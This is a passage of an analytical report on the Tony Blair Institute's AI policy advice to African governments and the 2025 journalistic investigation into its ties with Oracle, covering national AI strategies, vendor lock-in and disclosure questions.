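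Kenya's strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, and the government prepared it more thoroughly than Zambia seems to have prepared its own. Kenya started from a UNESCO assessment of the country's readiness and held interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and an online survey. Zambia also assessed its infrastructure and skills beforehand, but it did not hold a consultation on UNESCO's revised assessment until June 2026, when its strategy was about to expire.

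The other large difference is money. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reports that Kenya's government committed 152 billion shillings, or about $1.1 billion, to carry out its strategy by 2030, mainly for infrastructure. The government may not spend what it committed, and large Kenyan announcements can come to little, as the stalled Microsoft and G42 data centre shows. But because the government gave a figure, people can at least ask the finance ministry about it.

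### Ethiopia, from self-driving cars to an AI institute

The institute's AI work in Ethiopia began earlier, with a proposal less suited to the country's circumstances. In 2020 it was working on a draft AI policy that called for introducing self-driving cars, according to Agência Pública. Ethiopia was then close to civil war, and fighting began in the northern region of Tigray that November.

The draft made a commercial argument, citing an "enormous global market potential that lacks access to experimental settings" and presenting Ethiopia's varied terrain as ideal for testing. This gave car companies a reason to come to Ethiopia but had little to do with what Ethiopians needed from transport. One author seems to have noticed the problem, writing in the margin: "So we're saying test in Ethiopia because of its challenging terrain…?"

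A draft with a sceptical comment in it is not final advice, and the journalists did not report whether the proposal reached the government. The draft matters more for its date than for the cars. Former staff blame Ellison's money for the institute's habit of recommending technology that did not suit the country, but this draft predates his large donations, which began in 2021.

Ethiopia adopted a national AI policy in June 2024. It is not known whether the policy kept any of the 2020 draft. The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, which reports directly to the prime minister, leads the work and has developed a tool for detecting breast cancer. The courts are also testing an AI system. Onunwa and Shehu report that the 2025 federal budget gave the Ethiopian institute 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million), 42 per cent more than the year before.

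The Tony Blair Institute's support is small by comparison. The Gates Foundation's grant for the Institute's work with the Ethiopian institute is about $168,000 a year, roughly 2 per cent of that budget. Advice can matter more than its price suggests, particularly when it reaches the people who decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

Blair visited the Ethiopian institute in July 2026, and the two organisations agreed to expand their cooperation on AI development, technical training and the use of AI in public services. Worku Gachena, who heads the Ethiopian institute, thanked Blair's institute for supporting the country's digitalisation. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), a report from the state news agency, mentions no contract, sum or timetable, and no system that the two have built together.

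### Rwanda, Malawi and Asia

The institute and its predecessor have worked in Rwanda for more than fifteen years, but that does not by itself mean they advised the government on AI. The best-known results of their work there are the policy and coordination units and the vaccination records project. Rwanda tried in 2021 to find a cheaper database than Oracle's, which suggests that its officials made their own decisions about suppliers.

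In Malawi the institute has done both kinds of work. It built the machine-learning model for farm subsidies, but at a meeting in July 2026 President Peter Mutharika asked Blair to help find investors for mining and energy. Malawi was short of food, fuel, fertiliser and foreign currency, according to allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026). A count of countries where the institute works therefore overstates how many governments it advises on AI.

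In Asia, the institute's published advice includes the compute studies, which cover Indonesia, the Philippines, Vietnam and India, and the paper it released for the Indian summit. An Asian Development Bank profile of the institute also lists its 2026 paper on AI sovereignty. These general publications do not show what its staff have privately told any Asian government, or whether that government acted on the advice.

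### Strategies and the means to carry them out

Zambia's difficulties are common. By September 2025, African countries had published twelve national AI strategies and three national AI policies, by Munga and Quansah's count. Nearly all of these documents are soft law, meaning that they set a direction but cannot be enforced in court.

Onunwa and Shehu reviewed twenty countries and found that more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but "only a fraction" had attached budgets, laws or monitoring. Most governments relied on donors or on general technology budgets that ministers could easily divert. A ministry with no money of its own for AI has to work with whoever offers some, which helps to explain why outside advisers are so prominent.

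Onunwa and Shehu's scores are less useful than their descriptions. They marked each country out of 24 on twelve criteria, or two points each, so a country could score 20 with no legal framework and no monitoring. Ethiopia and Egypt, which both scored 20, have more in place than that, but neither has a binding AI law, and Ethiopia's policy lacks clear indicators for tracking progress. Kenya scored 19 with its AI bill still in draft. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) uses Kenya and Ethiopia as its case studies of the harm caused by weak institutions, although both are near the top of Onunwa and Shehu's ranking.

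Onunwa and Shehu judge Zambia more favourably than most, and cite it as proof that a smaller economy can make meaningful progress through early projects and a clear division of responsibilities. The 2026 pilots partly support that view, but at the consultation in Lusaka that June, Abdul Lamin, a UNESCO regional official, warned against mistaking a strategy for institutional readiness.

The Global Center goes further and asks whether many African governments turned to AI too early, before finishing the digital projects they had already promised. It considers Zambia's goals far too ambitious for the time allowed, since reliable electricity and rural internet connections alone would take longer than two years. It also worries that other people's priorities may come first when foreigners help write strategies. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, some African policymakers also warned against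 "copy-pasting" policies from elsewhere.

A strategy may still be worth having. The Global Center accepts that one can show investors that a government is serious and help ministries agree on what to pay for first. Writing one also costs far less than building a data centre. But it could take up the attention of the few officials who could otherwise be fixing the basic systems.

How serious this is depends on the kind of AI. In Zambia, 91 per cent of people live within reach of a 4G network, but only 33 per cent use the internet and 63 per cent own a mobile phone, according to the ITU's *Digital innovation profile* (2026). Most people who are offline therefore have coverage, and are probably held back by the cost of a phone and data or by not knowing how to use them. A government chatbot would miss the two thirds of the population who don't use the internet. A tool that helps tax officials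 check documents could work now, provided the office has power and the records are digital.

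## The 2025 investigation into the institute's ties with Oracle

The institute's main AI papers do not recommend Oracle, but former staff say they privately promoted Oracle's products to governments. Their allegations became public on 24 September 2025, when the British magazine *New Statesman* published *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025). The article reported an investigation by two newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale.

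### How the reporters worked

The reporters interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of whom spoke anonymously. According to Agência Pública, more than a dozen former employees had advised or written policy for governments in nine countries of the Global South. The reporters also used public documents and others obtained through freedom of information requests. The requested documents they describe concern Britain, so the evidence on Africa is mostly what people remembered.

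Daniel Howden and Beatriz Ramalho da Silva of the Lighthouse team explained their method on Computer Says Maybe, a technology podcast. They wrote to staff on LinkedIn, and most did not answer at first. Those who did were worried about the non-disclosure agreements they had signed, and it took months before some agreed to be quoted anonymously. After the first article appeared, staff began contacting the reporters.

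Twenty-nine people is a small share of the institute's more than 900 staff and many former staff, and unhappy employees have more reason to talk. But the agreements probably kept some critics quiet, and people who had worked in different countries gave similar accounts.

The reporters do not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and Geoghegan and Bulman write that there is "no suggestion of illegality". Agência Pública's harsher version leaves out that statement and quotes a former adviser who said the institute's role was to "go to developing economies and sell them Larry Ellison's gear".

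### Retreats, calls and a shared director

By 2023 the institute and Oracle were holding joint retreats at the institute's London headquarters, according to Geoghegan and colleagues. Benedict Macon-Cooney, the institute's chief policy strategist, and Awo Ablo sometimes attended. Oracle also hosted senior institute staff at its headquarters in Texas, and one institute employee's job was "scaling and managing" the partnership. Former staff recalled earlier, more secretive retreats at Ellison's properties in the United States.

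Ablo joined the boards of both organisations. This is the easiest finding to check, since Oracle has to name its directors publicly. Holding both seats is a plain conflict of interest, because directors have a duty to their company and Oracle sells to the kind of government that the institute advises.

The evidence about daily contact is more anecdotal. One former employee said Oracle staff put meetings in institute employees' calendars to "scope out opportunities" in the countries where they worked. Regular joint calls followed. Ramalho da Silva told Computer Says Maybe that institute staff also phoned ministers to arrange meetings for visiting Oracle teams. Business partners often do this, but ministers saw the institute's staff as trusted advisers, and one country director said ministers would call them on a Sunday evening.

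The institute replied that it and Oracle are "two separate entities" and that it is proud of their collaboration in some of the poorest countries. It also advertises the collaboration. Its *Digitising Senegal’s health-care system* describes how the two "teamed up" to create the health system that Senegal used for vaccinations. The disagreement is over whether the partnership affected the institute's advice, not over whether the two are legally separate.

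Macon-Cooney has said that there is "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced", meaning that the institute can spend them only on particular purposes. But if Ellison's money is set aside for technology work with governments, ringfencing does not remove the conflict, and the institute still has a strong reason to keep its largest known donor happy.

### Kenya and "Uncle Larry"

Former staff said the institute's work in Nairobi was once broad but shrank to promoting Oracle's technology. One former senior employee recalled that Kenyan officials heard so many pitches for Oracle that they spoke sarcastically of "Uncle Larry". Others who had worked in Kenya told Ramalho da Silva that from 2021 much of their job was introducing officials to Oracle.

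Public statements partly support the claims about the institute's ties with Oracle. In January 2024 Oracle announced plans for a cloud region in Nairobi, meaning local data centres where customers can rent computing. In Oracle's press release (2024), Rishon Chimboza, the institute's managing director for Africa, promised to "continue to support the Kenyan government and Oracle". *Oracle Set to Open a Public Cloud Region in Kenya* (Wanjala, 2024) included the same quotation that day. Another copy of the release from Oracle's website, with the same date, omits the quotation, and it is unclear why.

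A government and its supplier both want a data centre to open, but afterwards their interests conflict over price. An adviser who supports both will find it hard to help the government bargain for lower prices. Ramalho da Silva said Oracle had credited the institute with helping the deal go through. In January 2026 Oracle chose a site run by iXAfrica, a local company, to host its first public cloud region in Kenya, according to Capacity's *iXAfrica to host Oracle's first public cloud region in Kenya* (2026).

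However, the institute did not bring Oracle to Kenya. In March 2020, before Ellison's large donations, the Kenya Revenue Authority was already upgrading its Oracle hardware and database licences (*Upgrade of Oracle Hardware and Database Licenses Consolidation*). The authority would probably have kept buying from Oracle without any introductions.

The institute says it does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests or for any technology provider. This is hard to reconcile with the vaccination project, in which it helped create an Oracle product and discussed the product with more than thirty governments. Although the product was free, it could still have served Oracle's commercial interests, because suppliers often use free products to win paying customers.

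The institute also favoured an Oracle product in print in August 2024, when it found "good reasons" to build new British patient records on an existing Oracle system and called a rival system from Palantir "a controversial option". This became part of a wider dispute over who should handle British health data.

### Objections inside the institute

Ramalho da Silva said on the podcast that, according to her sources, the institute would refuse to work on a project when a government suggested one of Oracle's competitors. They also said that when some staff proposed open-source or locally run software, colleagues firmly rejected the idea.

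If this happened, the institute was not impartial. But Ramalho da Silva did not name the countries, products or dates, so the claim is difficult to check. Open-source software was at least a realistic alternative, since Ghana used it to run its COVID-19 vaccination campaign.

Two employees said that senior colleagues began removing sections about risk from their draft reports. The reporters have not published the drafts, and editors cut material for many reasons, including length. The institute's published papers contain little about risk, which is consistent with the allegation but does not prove it. The articles include no specific reply from the institute to this allegation.

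Marvin Akuagwuagwu was the only former employee who let the reporters use his name. He worked as a data analyst in the institute's Africa advisory unit in 2022 and 2023, mainly on COVID-19 vaccine delivery. He said senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about cybersecurity and unreliable electricity, including for a trial of drones to carry vaccines. "I'm an African, I have lived experience," he told the reporters, "but I wasn't being listened to."

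Akuagwuagwu also said the institute was getting countries with hunger and mass unemployment to commit to "fancy projects like using drones and AI". His account carries more weight than an anonymous one because he can be held to it. It is evidence that the institute was too enthusiastic about technology, but his published remarks do not mention Oracle. The institute has since moved some way towards his view, advising in February 2026 that basic records and reliable power should come first.

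### How a free system becomes expensive

Some former staff worried about vendor lock-in. One told Geoghegan and colleagues that governments advised to use Oracle's cloud could end up trapped and in debt, because the services were free at first but would "start charging in future".

Lock-in builds up gradually. A supplier gives a ministry its software free or at a discount. Clerks then enter records and learn the system, and programmers connect other systems to it, often using features that only this supplier offers. When the offer ends, the ministry can pay the full price or switch to another system. Switching means moving and checking every record, rewriting the connected programs, retraining staff and perhaps running both systems for a while.

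The supplier can therefore charge more than its rivals and still keep the customer. Suppose that leaving costs $5 million and a rival's system costs $1 million a year. Switching would cost the ministry $10 million over five years, so the existing supplier could charge almost $2 million a year and still be cheaper.

Kenya is an example of a customer that depends on Oracle. In March 2022 its National Treasury invited bids for Oracle licences for IFMIS, the system it uses to manage public money, in the tender *Supply, Delivery, Installation and Support of IFMIS Licenses* (2022). Resellers could compete to supply the licences, but presumably nobody could offer a different database. Many other large technology companies rely on the same kind of dependence.

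A free system does not always lead to lock-in. Ghana seems to have used Oracle's vaccination system very little, so it would have almost nothing to move when the free period ends.

### Rwanda's 2021 tender

The reporters' main example of lock-in is Rwanda's 2021 tender, in which officials complained about the cost of Oracle's systems and sought a cheaper database. Ramalho da Silva said the tender came from the revenue authority.

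The tender is good evidence that Oracle's databases can become a burden, but very weak evidence about the institute. Ramalho da Silva said on Computer Says Maybe that Oracle had first offered the system free or at a lower price. The published articles do not include the original price, the date of purchase or who recommended the system. A customer complaining about high costs in 2021 had probably been paying them for some time, so it very likely chose Oracle before Ellison's large donations began that year. The costs cannot have come from the vaccination system, which was free.

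The institute and its predecessor were already working in Rwanda, so they could have advised on the purchase, but no evidence has emerged that they did.

The tender also shows that the Rwandan officials thought they could leave Oracle, but it is not clear whether they did. Ramalho da Silva said that many ministries still use Oracle databases and that in 2024 the company was talking about building a data centre in Rwanda.

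### Did the advice lead to contracts?

Nobody has publicly traced a government's contract with Oracle to the institute's advice. The closest cases are the Nairobi cloud region, which is Oracle's own investment, and the vaccination system, which Oracle provided for free, though either could lead to sales later.

The institute says that it takes no part in its client governments' procurement and that the choice of provider is "solely a government decision". Even if this is true, the institute could still have a lot of influence, because officials make many of the important choices before they invite bids. If advisers persuade a minister to put all health records in one cloud database, and introduce only one company that sells such databases, that company has a large advantage in the bidding. The tender documents would not mention the advisers, so anyone checking for this influence would need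 to compare the advisers' presentations with the specifications that officials wrote afterwards. The reporters have not published such a comparison for any country.

After the press coverage, Britain's Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists asked the institute whether it had lobbied ministers for paying clients. The office's *Summary of investigation* (2025), published on 9 December, concluded that the institute had not done any unregistered consultant lobbying. But the registrar relied on the institute's own assurances, and the law covers only paid approaches to British ministers and the most senior officials, so a pitch to a Kenyan minister would fall outside it.

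### Critics and partner governments

Most of the named academic critics have spoken about Britain. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, said the institute was not trying to build capacity within the health service and was saying "let's outsource to our buddies". The argument applies differently in a poor country, where a ministry with few engineers has better reasons to buy from outside but will also find it harder to leave its supplier.

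Howden criticised the research behind the advice. He said Blair claimed in 2024 that AI could cut one in five British civil service jobs. The institute had given ChatGPT an American government list of tasks and asked which ones AI could do. ChatGPT's answers are weak evidence for a claim about jobs, and would be even weaker in a country where many records are on paper.

The Global Center on AI Governance worries about foreign priorities in African countries' national strategies. This concern applies to the institute, but also to the European donors behind Kenya's strategy and to Huawei, which trains Zambian officials while hoping to sell to their government.

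Partner governments have been more positive. When the vaccination project began, Kwame Amponsa-Achiano of the Ghana Health Service said that digital records would be more secure than paper and that people would no longer have to worry about losing their cards, according to Oracle. Kenya's president, William Ruto, welcomed the Nairobi cloud region for the jobs it would bring.

Senegal is probably the best example in the institute's favour. During the pandemic the country needed a digital register quickly so it could vaccinate the most vulnerable people first. The institute says it helped the president's team, the health ministry and Oracle set one up. By early 2022 health workers had given more than 1.5 million doses, which they were recording in Oracle's system, and Senegal had an international vaccine pass.

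All these accounts come from Oracle or the institute, and officials rarely criticise a gift or an investment when it is announced. The leaders of Ethiopia's AI institute and Malawi's government were still seeking Blair's help in July 2026, after the allegations had become public, which is more telling. They may have wanted his contacts as much as his staff's advice.

### Funding and disclosure by late 2026

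In the spring of 2025 the institute also launched an "AI Incubator" to develop its own tools to help political leaders make decisions. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva reported in early 2026, in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, that the institute planned to sell the tools to governments, particularly in the Gulf. One planned product was a dashboard for leaders, much like an automated delivery unit. Former employees said the products were unfinished, and the institute declined to comment.

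Ellison had planned to pay for the Incubator but decided not to, according to the reporters' sources, so the institute took money from its other work. Late in 2025 it laid off dozens of staff. Ellison's refusal suggests that the institute has its own ambitions and does not simply carry out his. But if it sells software to governments that it also advises, it will have a direct financial interest in its recommendations, regardless of its ties with Oracle.

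The institute's corporate network includes other technology companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with Oracle in cloud services. Their membership makes the institute a little less dependent on Ellison, but it also means more of its funders have something to sell to governments. The institute told Amin and Geoghegan that it has a "rigorous independence policy" with members and does not lobby for them. It had never published a list of the members or their fees.

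The reporters sent more questions that month. Geoghegan wrote on 30 September 2026 that the institute had refused to answer them and had accused the reporters of "a partisan anti-TBI agenda". The institute could answer much of the criticism by publishing who pays for each country team and which suppliers the team has introduced to officials.
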